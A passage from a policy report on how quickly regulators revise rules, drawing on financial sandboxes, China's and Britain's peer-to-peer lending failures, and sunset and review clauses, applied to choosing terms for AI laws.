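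One of those rules decides how much of an issuer's backing must be in the safest assets, so that customers can get their money back quickly. The original proposal required some issuers to forecast withdrawals over the next 14 days and add a buffer based on their past forecasting errors. Firms in the sandbox warned that forecasts could be harder on small issuers. The FCA's *Crypto Regime Stablecoin issuance* (2026) replaced the forecast with a simpler calculation. These issuers must now hold a share of the backing in short-term deposits and government debt equal to the larger of:

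- 5% of the backing, or
- the largest share that customers withdrew on any one day in the last 180 days on which they could withdraw.

Issuers must hold another 5% in bank deposits that they can withdraw on demand. If customers took out 8% on the worst day, for example, the issuer needs 8% in the safest assets plus the 5% in deposits. The FCA also made issuers recalculate the figure every day instead of every 14 days, because the calculation no longer requires a forecast.

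The sandbox was only one cause of the change. The FCA had also asked the public about the proposal, and some of the 41 responses on this point also called the calculation too complicated or objected to relying on forecasts. The FCA might have made the same change without a trial. The trial may have helped mainly by confirming that firms trying to comply had this problem in practice.

The sandbox trial was quick, with final rules about seven months after applications opened. But Payment Expert's *FCA sets final crypto rules, Bank takes systemic stablecoins* (2026) reports that the regime takes effect on 25 October 2027. The evidence from the trial will be at least 16 months old by then, so most of the delay between gathering evidence and applying the rules comes after the sandbox has finished.

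An earlier British trial contributed to a new obligation for banks. Open banking lets customers share their account data and make payments through other companies. The body responsible for it used the sandbox to test recurring payments that customers don't have to approve each time. It checked whether customers understood the payments and drew up guidelines to protect them. The competition authority then required the nine biggest banking groups to support these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. This trial probably had more influence than most because the organisation running it also wrote the technical standards.

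In both British cases, the people in charge had a particular rule or standard in mind before the trial began. When a start-up tests its own product, the FCA may learn something useful, but nobody necessarily has plans to use the result. The FCA plans to run more trials with groups of firms so that it can compare evidence on how its proposals work in practice, according to *Innovation Insights*, a report on its work in 2025. Group trials are a better way to speed up revision than admitting more firms one at a time.

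### Europe's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, as the Council of the EU confirmed. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026. That state was Spain, whose sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). In August 2025, 16 countries had not announced plans.

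A company in one of these sandboxes can develop and test a system under supervision before selling it. If it follows the authorities' guidance in good faith, they can't fine it under the Act for violations during the trial, and it can use the trial records to help show that it complies. It still has to compensate anyone it harms. Some critics think this liability will deter developers, but removing it would leave patients or job applicants without compensation for harm from a trial they may not have chosen to join.

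Under the Act, national authorities must send the EU's AI Office yearly reports on incidents and lessons learned, which are meant to inform future revisions. This is more than many financial sandboxes require, but nobody has to change a rule because of a report. Correcting a fault in the Act's core definitions would still take the full legislative process.

The timetable is a more immediate problem. The main high-risk duties apply from December 2027, four months after the new deadline for sandboxes. British firms need about that long to get from application to the start of a test. A country that opens its sandbox at the deadline will have few, if any, completed trials before the duties begin, so lawmakers will have learned almost nothing from them by then. The sandboxes could still help with later revisions.

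The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). A single European sandbox could avoid some of the trouble GFIN had with differing entry criteria. Giving priority to small firms makes sense as economic policy, since large companies can afford lawyers, but it is poorly suited to learning about the most powerful models.

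### Utah and the SANDBOX Act

American states have also tried financial sandboxes, but these may attract few firms. Allen found that Arizona's had one current participant and 13 former ones after five years.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created a "learning laboratory" in which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy studies particular uses of AI and advises the legislature. A participating company can negotiate an agreement that reduces its fines or gives it time to fix a violation before the state penalises it. Under the 2024 law, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it once for up to another 12.

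The office chose mental health as its first subject. In March 2025 the legislature drew on its work to pass a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies can do with users' data. Utah thus had a new general rule, stricter than what came before, about a year after creating the office. This is an encouraging example of fast revision, but the office could have studied chatbots and consulted clinicians without offering any company relief from the law.

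The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, is much broader. It would let AI companies ask for a waiver or modification of federal regulations that hold back their products. The White House's science and technology office would run the programme and pass each request to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency didn't answer in time, it would be presumed to have no objection. The White House office could also overrule a refusal on appeal. A waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

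The bill requires yearly reports to Congress on the waivers, so legislators would at least see which rules companies most wanted to escape. This would help them identify burdensome rules, but they would learn little about which rules are too weak, because no company applies for a stricter rule. Ten years is also long enough for a business to become as entrenched as Canada's crypto platforms, and an understaffed agency could grant waivers by default if it missed deadlines.

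### What small trials can teach about frontier models

Most of the companies in these schemes are very small. In 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the FCA's sandbox and its related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. Almost a third of applications involved AI. The FCA also opened a "Supercharged Sandbox" for AI, which provides data and computing power. The FCA supported 23 of the 132 firms that applied to it.

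Regulators can learn much about how companies use AI from trials like these. Bourn AI, a firm in the main sandbox, tested generative AI for assessing small businesses' credit, and Count Finance tested fully automated financial advice. A regulator can check whether the advice is suitable and whether staff notice mistakes. The AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so European officials could use similar trials to learn which of the Act's requirements are useful and which only create paperwork.

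Regulators learn much less about frontier models from sandboxes. A start-up that rents a model from a large developer usually can't show a regulator how the developer trained it, what dangerous abilities it has or how well the developer protects it from theft. Limiting the number of customers also works better for some risks than for others. A test with 200 customers limits the damage from an automated adviser's bad recommendations to those customers' savings. But if a model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, one malicious user may be enough to cause widespread harm.

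Trials can also be slow relative to AI progress. A British trial can take 13 months from application to final report, and METR's time horizon could grow roughly four- to tenfold in that time. The start-up may switch to a newer model before the test is over, leaving the regulator to work out which results still apply. Findings about how staff check the model's work will probably last longer than findings about what the model can't do.

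A sandbox for frontier developers would avoid some of these problems. There are so few of these developers that a regulator could include them all, which would remove the skewed sample that worries Allen. But capture would be a bigger danger, since these companies know far more about their models than any regulator does and have much more money than a start-up. They would also have little reason to join where the law places few requirements on them that a sandbox could relax. Sarro notes that Canada's crypto platforms sought entry only because broad prohibitions already covered them.

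The stablecoin trial is therefore a better model for frontier AI than a sandbox that relaxes rules. A regulator could draft a safety test or a security standard and have every frontier developer try it on a current model. Officials would find out what the test costs and whether developers can pass it without making their models safer. They could then correct the rule before it took effect, as the FCA did with its calculation. Participation would probably have to be compulsory, because a developer that expected to do badly would otherwise stay out.

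## Peer-to-peer lending in China and Britain: light rules tightened late

Peer-to-peer lending platforms assess people and small firms that want to borrow, match them with private lenders and charge a fee. In the original model, the lender bears the loss if a borrower doesn't repay.

China and Britain both let peer-to-peer lending grow under light rules and tightened them only years after the first warnings. This delay is relevant to AI because many people who favour light rules for it assume that a lenient start is safe, since officials can tighten the rules if something goes wrong.

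### China's growth without rules

China's big state-owned banks lent mostly to state firms and paid savers little interest, so small businesses wanted credit and savers wanted better returns. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with executives, lawyers and officials. It reports that regulators left peer-to-peer platforms alone from 2007 until 2015, partly because the government wanted to encourage innovation and widen access to finance.

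Chinese officials saw the danger early. On 13 September 2011, the banking regulator warned in a notice that peer-to-peer loans were likely to turn into illegal fundraising, according to Xinhua's *Banking watchdog warns of P2P loan risk* (2011). The notice told banks to keep their staff out of the business but placed no duties on the platforms. In 2013 the central bank surveyed platforms in Hunan, Shanghai and Chongqing. ChinaFile's *Central Bank Raises the Red Flag over P2P Lending Risks* reports that some were pooling customers' money and guaranteeing loans far beyond their means. Five of them had yearly turnovers of 80 million to 500 million yuan but registered capital of only 3 million to 10 million.

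The guarantees mattered most. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, explains that platforms competed for lenders by promising to repay them if borrowers defaulted. A platform that did this took on a bank's risks without a bank's reserves, so a few defaults could start a run. By 2016 almost all Chinese platforms worked this way. Huang also gives yearly lending in billions of US dollars:

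| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.5 | 23.8 | 97.6 | 201.3 | 327.8 | 207.6 |
| Britain | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

In December 2015 the platform Ezubao collapsed. It was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and its chairman admitted at trial that the company had invented projects to attract funds. Caixin's *Fintech Focus* (2018) puts the damage at more than 50 billion yuan from 900,000 investors, while Huang lists 38 billion yuan as unpaid. Thousands of victims protested in the streets. The industry peaked around that time, with about 3,400 platforms operating. Officials later put the peak at about 5,000, which may include platforms that had already stopped operating.

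The banking regulator issued draft rules the same month and took nearly eight months to finish them, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China Issues Online Lending Rules*. It announced the final version, the Interim Measures, in August 2016. The rules limited platforms to matching lenders with borrowers. Platforms could not take deposits or guarantee loans, and they had to keep customers' money at a bank and register with local authorities. One person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million across all of them. When the regulator announced the rules, it called almost half of the 2,000 or so platforms "problematic", according to SHINE's *CBRC acts to control US$93b P2P sector as 50% of sites face woes*.

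### From strict rules to closure

Lending kept growing for more than a year after the Interim Measures and reached 2.8 trillion yuan in 2017. Chen and colleagues found that officials changed the registration requirements so often that platforms couldn't register in practice. In Shenzhen a platform seemed to need approval from seven departments. The city's conditions also excluded the small banks that had charged 100,000 to 200,000 yuan a year to hold customers' money, and the big banks charged about ten times as much. Yet platforms still faced no minimum capital requirement, so a badly funded newcomer could enter the market.

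Between June and August 2018, 243 platforms failed, and investors protested again. The industry had about 1.49 trillion yuan in outstanding loans that year. The regulator ordered four state companies that manage bad debts to step in, though reports differed on whether they would buy the loans or only help recover them. By the end of March 2019, 1,021 platforms were still operating and 5,595 had failed or run into trouble, according to TechNode's *P2P lending in crisis as regulatory bubble pops* (2019).

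The government then pushed the rest to close or convert into licensed lenders. In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said that 29 platforms remained and that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, Chen, Leng and Woo reported for Reuters. That is more than half of the loans outstanding in 2018. By mid-November no platforms were left, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reports that police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan by the following February. That was about a tenth of the debt.

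Scholars disagree about how much of this the regulators caused. Huang and Wang (2021), in *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China*, blame regulation, especially its division between central and local authorities, more than business failure. Chen and colleagues add that confusion over the rules may have encouraged borrowers to default, hoping their platform couldn't sue them. But three years before the Interim Measures, the central bank had found platforms with guarantees they couldn't honour, and in 19% of the 6,292 collapses Huang counts, the owners had run off. The late rules probably made the losses larger and more sudden, but many platforms would have failed anyway.

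### Britain's slower and smaller failure

Britain was never as lenient as China. The FCA took over regulation of peer-to-peer lending in April 2014, and its rules required platforms to get authorisation, protect customers' money and limit how they advertised. But the capital requirement was low. Chen and colleagues cite an FCA example in which a platform with £3 billion of loans needed only £1.9 million of its own resources. Existing platforms could also operate under interim permissions while the FCA considered their applications.

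The FCA had promised to review the rules after one year and again in 2016. In February 2015 it found that the market was growing quickly but saw no need for changes. It started the second review in July 2016 and published a list of emerging concerns. By December it had found "evidence of potential investor detriment" (*Interim feedback to the call for input to the post-implementation review*, 2016). Some platforms kept funds to cover bad loans, which investors could mistake for a guarantee. Others offered investors early access to money lent on multi-year terms. Some had no adequate plan for collecting the remaining loans if the platform failed.

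The FCA planned to consult on new rules in the first quarter of 2017. It opened that consultation on 27 July 2018, almost 16 months late, and issued the final rules on 4 June 2019, according to its *PS19/14* (2019). From 9 December 2019, platforms needed better governance and controls, had to give investors a minimum set of information, and had to check that investors without an adviser understood the product.

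Lendy, a platform that financed property developers, collapsed in May 2019, the month before the final rules came out (Fieldfisher's *P2Ps*). The FCA was able to act against it without those rules. The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told Parliament that the FCA had already restricted Lendy's assets and that Lendy had faced a court petition to appoint a liquidator (Rigby (2026), in *Lendy*). Two other platforms, Collateral and FundingSecure, also failed.

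People who lost money are still complaining about the FCA's conduct in those years. The independent commissioner who reviews such complaints described "significant consumer harm" in the market between 2014 and 2018, but had not upheld the narrow points in individual cases (Office of the Complaints Commissioner, *Annual Report 2024/25*, 2025). A year later, the commissioner was still considering whether to suggest a further investigation (Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, *Annual Report 2025/26*, 2026). The commissioner has since partly upheld one complaint, finding that the FCA missed its 12-month legal deadline for deciding whether to authorise the platform MoneyThing (Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, 2026).

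### Why officials waited

Divided responsibility slowed China's regulation of the platforms. In 2013 its authorities could not agree on who should oversee them. Jo (2016), in *In the news*, describes the need for agreement among several agencies as a longstanding obstacle, and four agencies had to issue the 2016 rules jointly. The agencies then left much of the supervision to local governments, which passed it down to district offices. An official at a northern branch of the banking regulator told Reuters that this was "mission impossible" because there were so many platforms (Asian Legal Business). Britain was also slow, although it had one regulator with clear authority.

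Missing data is a weaker explanation. One official told Chen and colleagues that China's banking regulator still knew little about the platforms in 2015. But the central bank's survey had found the main problems two years earlier, so the government knew enough to start on basic protections. The FCA had evidence from supervising platforms directly, but it wanted more research before changing its rules and said it would propose changes only if the benefits outweighed the costs. That is a sensible test for a final rule, but it need not have delayed a consultation by more than a year.

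Both governments also wanted the industry to succeed. China promoted it under its "Internet Plus" policy. Britain let savers hold peer-to-peer loans in tax-free accounts from 2016, the year the FCA published its concerns. The British trade body UKCFA argued that the FCA should enforce its existing rules better instead of writing new ones. Nobody has shown that lobbying caused the British delay. The argument about enforcement also had some merit, since Chinese law already prohibited fundraising fraud and unlicensed deposit-taking, and the authorities could have acted against many platforms without any new rule. But a rule requiring platforms to keep customers' money at a bank would have made theft harder.

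The industry's growth then made tightening harder. At a meeting in May 2013, most Chinese officials thought the industry was too small to need its own rules. By the time they wrote those rules, the industry was too large for local offices to supervise. This is Collingridge's dilemma, except that officials already knew about the main dangers when the industry was small.

By 2016, a Chinese platform risked losing its lenders if it stopped guaranteeing loans, and left them unpaid if it closed. The FCA faced a milder version of this problem. It noted that platforms that failed to qualify for full authorisation would put their existing borrowers and lenders at risk, and it knew that some had poor plans for closing down. Canada's regulators later let entrenched crypto platforms stay on special terms. China closed its lending platforms, and investors bore most of the loss.

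### Credit for people the banks refused

Light rules also had benefits. Only about a quarter of Chinese manufacturers had a bank loan or credit line in a World Bank survey that Chen and colleagues cite. In a survey of members of Paipaidai, one of the earliest platforms, nearly 60% had never borrowed before. Between 20% and 40% of peer-to-peer lending in 2015 went to businesses, mostly small ones. The platforms' interest rates were around 10%, compared with about 20% for other informal loans.

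These figures show that the platforms reached new borrowers, but not how much the loans helped them. Someone who has never borrowed may never have been refused by a bank, and some people took loans from one platform to repay another. The 10% rate may also be what lenders earned rather than what borrowers paid. A fintech executive told Chen and colleagues that one well-known platform charged borrowers 30% and paid lenders 10%.

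It is also unclear how much of this credit depended on the absence of rules. The same executive thought a Chinese platform that only matched lenders with borrowers was "doomed", so an early ban on guarantees might have kept the industry small. But British peer-to-peer lending grew about eightfold between 2013 and 2018, mostly under rules that protected customers' money. After China's platforms closed, Ant, the financial company behind the payment app Alipay, met much of the demand by connecting borrowers with banks. It had 2.2 trillion yuan of loans outstanding in June 2020, more than the whole peer-to-peer industry had in 2018. Regulators soon restricted that business too.

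Tighter rules may have reduced peer-to-peer lending in Britain. The number of platforms fell from 63 in January 2019 to 41 in June 2026, and the market shrank from about £6 billion to £1.4 billion, according to the FCA's *The Financial Conduct Authority's response to the Complaints Commissioner's Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Only one platform has failed since 2021. The FCA credits its stronger rules, although a smaller market would probably have had fewer failures anyway. The FCA also reports that some firms have successfully moved to other funding, so some of the lending that left the market has continued.

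### The power to revise and the decision to use it

In both countries, most of the delay came before officials had published a draft:

| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | September 2011 | July 2016 |
| Draft rules | December 2015 | July 2018 |
| Rules in force | August 2016 | December 2019 |
| Months from warning to draft | 51 | 25 |
| Months from draft to force | 8 | 16 |
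| **Total months** | **59** | **41** |

The totals depend on which events count as the warning and the binding change. If the count starts with ChinaFile's July 2013 account of the central bank's survey, China took 37 months instead of 59. Counting an April 2016 order that platforms keep customers' money at a bank as the binding change would take four months off either figure. Even on the shortest count, China took far longer to decide to act than to write the rules.

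Both regulators had the power to act sooner. Britain had moved the industry to the FCA partly because the previous regulator had little power to make rules, but the FCA then took two years to propose using its own. China took only eight months to act once Ezubao's victims were protesting in the streets. Faster procedures would have saved some time in Britain and very little in China.

A trigger fixed in advance, like the ones Schrepel proposes for EU laws, might have helped more. If the officials who met in May 2013 had agreed on a size at which the industry would need its own rules, they might have had to start writing them within about a year, because lending more than quadrupled in 2014. But a trigger would not have improved the rules themselves, and China's confused registration system did a lot of damage.

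These two cases show that regulators with the power to revise rules quickly may leave it unused for years. The harm from waiting also depends heavily on how fast the market grows. British lending grew by about a third between 2016 and 2018, while the FCA prepared its proposals. Chinese lending grew about 36-fold between 2013, when the central bank reported the problems, and 2016, when the rules took effect. Two cases can't show how often a lenient start goes wrong. People study these two because platforms failed, and a country that tightened its rules in time would attract less attention.

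## Sunset clauses and compulsory reviews

Legislatures sometimes try to prevent delays like those over peer-to-peer lending by writing a date into a law. A sunset clause ends the law on that date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to evaluate the law by that date but leaves it in force whatever they find.

### How an end date changes the default

Repealing an ordinary American law normally requires both houses of Congress to agree and the president to sign, so any one of the three can usually keep the law in force by refusing. Under a sunset clause, the law expires unless all three agree to renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces this argument for sunset clauses back to the first Congress, when Elbridge Gerry wanted an end date on a law taxing imports because otherwise the president or a single house could block its repeal.

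Some arithmetic helps to show when each default is better. Suppose the legislature is deadlocked when the date arrives. Let *q* be the chance that the law is still worth having, *B* the cost of keeping a bad law and *G* the cost of losing a good one. Deadlock then costs (1 − *q*)*B* on average if the law is permanent and *qG* if it expires, so a sunset is better only if

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qG*.

If a law has an 80% chance of still being useful, automatic expiry is the better default only if keeping a bad law would do more than four times as much harm as losing a good one. Frequent deadlock in the legislature makes the choice of default matter more, but it doesn't change which default is better. The formula leaves out what may be the most common case for AI, a law that is worth keeping but needs amending. An end date might help there by forcing legislators to reopen the text.

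### Gersen's case for temporary laws

Gersen, a law professor, argues that temporary laws suit new risks. Legislators who respond to a new risk know little about it and may be under pressure from a frightened public. A temporary law makes them or their successors decide again later, with more information and perhaps less panic. Venture capitalists similarly fund start-ups in stages and keep the option to stop. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they must come back in a few years, because legislators can punish those who misled them.

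Gersen thinks a permanent law is better when the first decision is probably right, because a second vote would teach legislators little and give opponents an easy chance to end the law.

AI policy is clearly uncertain enough to fit the argument for sunset clauses, but Gersen describes two ways their benefits can disappear. First, legislators may ignore what they have learned. Congress extended a tax credit for employers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Second, if complying is expensive, companies that expect the law to end may do as little as possible and wait. The law then looks ineffective, and legislators may drop a rule that would have worked if companies had expected it to last. A two-year rule on protecting AI models from theft could easily fail this way, since a developer might wait for it to expire rather than rebuild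 its security.

Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws work better when the missing information comes from outside the law, such as from scientific research. Much of the evidence about what AI models can do is of this kind, but evidence about how much a safety rule costs, or whether it changes companies' behaviour, comes from applying the rule.

Temporary laws also carry political risks. A majority that passes one puts the subject on a future legislature's agenda, but also gives that legislature a chance to rewrite the law. In 1992, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs. Temporary laws may also cost lobbyists less to obtain, so smaller groups can compete for favours. Gersen sees this as more democratic but possibly more wasteful, and thinks most end dates are more likely to be motivated by politics than by a wish to learn.

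### Whether end dates win votes

Supporters often recommend sunsets to get controversial bills passed, since opponents know they will have another chance. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults. Each read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and whether it had no sunset, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

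Sunset clauses did not raise support for laws overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect and suggest that frequent sunsets could gradually make legislation more conservative.

The experiment measured the opinions of ordinary people in late 2019, and members of Congress bargain under different pressures. Each of the 18 combinations of law and sunset had only about 90 participants. Earlier research that Underhill and Ayres cite also suggested that bills with sunsets are more likely to pass. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that an end date would reliably win over opponents of a strict AI law.

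Lawmakers can also use an end date to make a bill look cheaper. Making some provisions of the 2017 tax cuts temporary reduced the projected ten-year cost of the cuts from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics predicted that Congress would extend the cuts before they expired, and in 2025 it made most of them permanent.

### Whether temporary laws lead to learning

Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in Israel's first Knesset, or parliament, to 15.41% in the 19th, which sat from 2013 to 2015, according to Bar-Siman-Tov in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*. Many scholars see such laws as a tool for experiments, in which a legislature tries a policy, measures the result and revises it. Bar-Siman-Tov found a large gap between that theory and the Knesset's practice.

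Most of the temporary laws expired, although scholars commonly assume that legislatures renew almost everything. End dates can therefore remove laws from the books, but legislators may not have learned from those laws, because a law written for a passing emergency would expire on time even if nobody had evaluated it.

Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), at RAND Europe and the University of Potsdam, were less hopeful about using sunsets to clear out old rules. Their *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* compared nine countries and the EU and found only limited effects on regulatory burdens. They argue that an approaching end date alerts the ministries and interest groups that originally wanted the rule, which know the subject well and organise to defend it, while officials who want fewer rules have no comparable allies. The two findings are compatible if many of Israel's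 temporary laws had nobody who cared enough to defend them.

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) claims a far larger benefit. It uses data from 1963 to 2022 to compare how incomes changed in US states that adopted sunset laws with how they changed in states that hadn't. Real GDP per person rose by about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption, according to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* gives a range of 27% to 60% for laws that put an end date on agencies.

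A gain of 27% over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have more than doubled a state's growth rate for a decade. Reviewing state agencies seems unlikely to have done this, especially since Gersen cites an earlier assessment that these laws had abolished only trivial regulations. More likely, some adopting states were about to grow quickly anyway. Texas, for example, passed its sunset law in 1977, during an oil boom.

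The study's results support this suspicion. When Jones and Quandt excluded states without a close match, the average effect became meaningfully smaller, and for some groups of adopters the estimate was negative. They interpret the gain as a one-time clear-out of wasteful agencies rather than a lasting rise in growth. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for more accountable state government, and Jones works at Vulcan Technologies. These affiliations don't make the estimate wrong, and the data and code are public, but other economists should reproduce the estimate before anyone relies on it.

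Tennessee is perhaps a better case to study than the national average. Its agencies' rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Jones and Quandt compared Tennessee with a weighted mix of similar states and estimated that it gained about $3,000 per person after its 1991 law. The results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive.

Even if all these gains are real, they come from removing rules, not from keeping a demanding AI rule up to date. GDP is also a poor measure of the value of a safety rule whose main benefit is preventing a rare disaster.

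### Reviews that require no decision

A review clause avoids the risk that a good law will lapse, but lawmakers can ignore the review's findings. EU lawmakers use these clauses widely. In *EU Review Clauses in Need of Review?*, Weber, Edwards and Huber (2017) found that some combine different terms, such as "review" and "report". The EU's audit office later examined whether the Commission carried out its reviews as required.

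The results appeared in 2018 in the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation*. The auditors sampled the work of four Commission departments from 2013 to 2016 and found:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Did new laws include a review clause? | 32 of 34 |
| Was the review on time? | 16 of 85 |
| How late was the average review? | Just over a year, or 16 months for full evaluations |
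| Did the review state a clear outcome or next steps? | 79 of 88 |
| Did Parliament react within six months? | 17 of 77 |
| Did the Council react within six months? | 27 of 77 |

The Commission carried out the reviews, usually late, and lawmakers seldom responded soon afterwards, though the auditors point out that Parliament and the Council may still use a report later. Few EU members publish a response to evaluations of their own national laws either, according to the OECD's *Keeping rules fit for purpose through evaluation and review*.

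A review can also identify a serious problem without changing anything. In November 2013, a European Commission review acknowledged that official car tests might not reflect real driving, and that cars could therefore emit more than the legal limits. The Commission's impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle emissions, published two months later, did not take this into account. In September 2015, the Dieselgate scandal revealed that Volkswagen had programmed cars to recognise the tests and pollute less during them. Road tests would have made this cheating much harder.

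AI laws are harder to review because the technology changes so quickly. Commission guidance recommends at least three full years of data before a full evaluation. If AI capability doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in that time, so the oldest data would describe a very different technology. Yearly reviews, such as those the AI Act and California's frontier AI law require, rely on much less data. The AI Act's first broad evaluation is due in August 2028. If it is 16 months late, as the average evaluation in the auditors' sample was, capability would grow another sixfold during the delay at the same doubling rate.

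### How a popular cybersecurity law expired

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks. It protects companies that share technical details of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, from some lawsuits and from antitrust law. The government can't release the information under public records laws. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies must remove personal information before sharing anything.

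Congress gave the law a ten-year term because some members were worried about the powers it created, and privacy was a primary concern (Lawfare, 2025). The law expired at the end of that term even though recent inspectors' reviews had not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of it.

Congress has extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) through government funding bills. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) describes the first extension, which came when Congress ended a government shutdown. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) covers the second, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports the third.

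| Date | Event | Time until the next expiry |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Congress passes the law | Almost ten years |
| 30 September 2025 | The law expires | |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it | 11 weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | The law expires again | |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress revives it | 8 months |
| September 2026 | Congress moves the end date to 11 December | 10 weeks from the old end date |

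On 8 December 2026, three days before the next expiry, House leaders introduced a spending bill that included another extension of the cyber information-sharing law. The bill would fund the government until 19 March, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill* (Matishak, 2026).

Hardly anyone wants the law to end. The Trump administration has asked for a straightforward renewal, and a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to extend it to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked any long extension. Paul would support the law if it included an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. His complaint is mainly about a government agency that shares the law's initials, CISA.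 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, has accused him of confusing the two.

Paul's cause may be good, but it has little to do with whether companies should share warnings about cyberattacks. If the law had been permanent, Paul could still have proposed the amendment, but he could not have used the law's survival to bargain for it. Gersen predicts this effect, noting that an end date gives future committee chairs more influence over a law's contents.

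People disagree about how much damage the lapses did. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that uncertainty slowed the sharing of information. It cites the security chief of a health-industry group, who saw companies become less willing to share with the government, and a software trade body whose members consulted lawyers more often. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of cybersecurity companies, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. CNAS wants a permanent law and so has reason to emphasise the harm, while Daniel's members already had established ways of sharing. The effect on existing networks was probably modest, but it is hard to measure how many warnings companies chose not to send.

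The end date also hasn't led Congress to update the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel wants new definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Congress has extended the law three times since November 2025 without making this change. Daniel recommends a medium-length extension of the current text to give lawmakers time to write a better one, because they can't redesign a law while rushing to keep it from expiring.

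The need for sharing has meanwhile grown. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress in November 2026 to extend the law for ten more years, warning that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. The House version of the annual defence bill includes the extension, but the Senate version doesn't. The Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Paul will no longer chair the committee. The law's future may therefore depend more on the midterm elections than on what Congress has learned about it.

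### Choosing an end date for an AI law

Utah has used a short sunset for AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to lapse a year later, but the legislature extended it to July 2027. In the margin model, with capability doubling every six months and a six-month evidence lag, the 26-month extension needs a safety margin of about 40, compared with 8 for a one-year term. Utah's requirement that companies tell people when they are dealing with AI could well have a margin that large, but a list of tests for dangerous abilities probably would not.

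At the other extreme, the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. At the same rate, ten years would bring 20 doublings, or about a millionfold growth, so the ban would have expired far too late to correct a mistake. Gersen expects interest groups to treat a law with a distant end date as if it were permanent, at least in its early years, and they would have had good reason to treat this ban that way.

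Choosing the shortest term wouldn't solve the problem, because companies would have little reason to invest in complying, officials would have little evidence by the first vote, and Congress has struggled to pass even routine extensions on time. A one-year term suits a requirement that depends closely on current AI capability, such as a compute threshold or a list of tests. Duties to report accidents and protect whistleblowers depend less on current capability and can be permanent, with a review clause.

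Legislators also need to ask who gains if a law expires because nobody acts. When the 2015 cybersecurity law expired, companies lost legal protection, so many of the country's most powerful business groups lobbied to renew it. It lapsed at least twice anyway. An AI safety law would have weaker defenders, because the companies it covers could escape its requirements by waiting for it to expire. Wegrich and colleagues found that end dates mobilise a rule's supporters, but that helps little if those supporters are a few campaign groups and the opponents are among the richest companies in the world. By contrast, AI companies would have had to lobby to renew the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, because deadlock at the end of the term would have returned power to the states.

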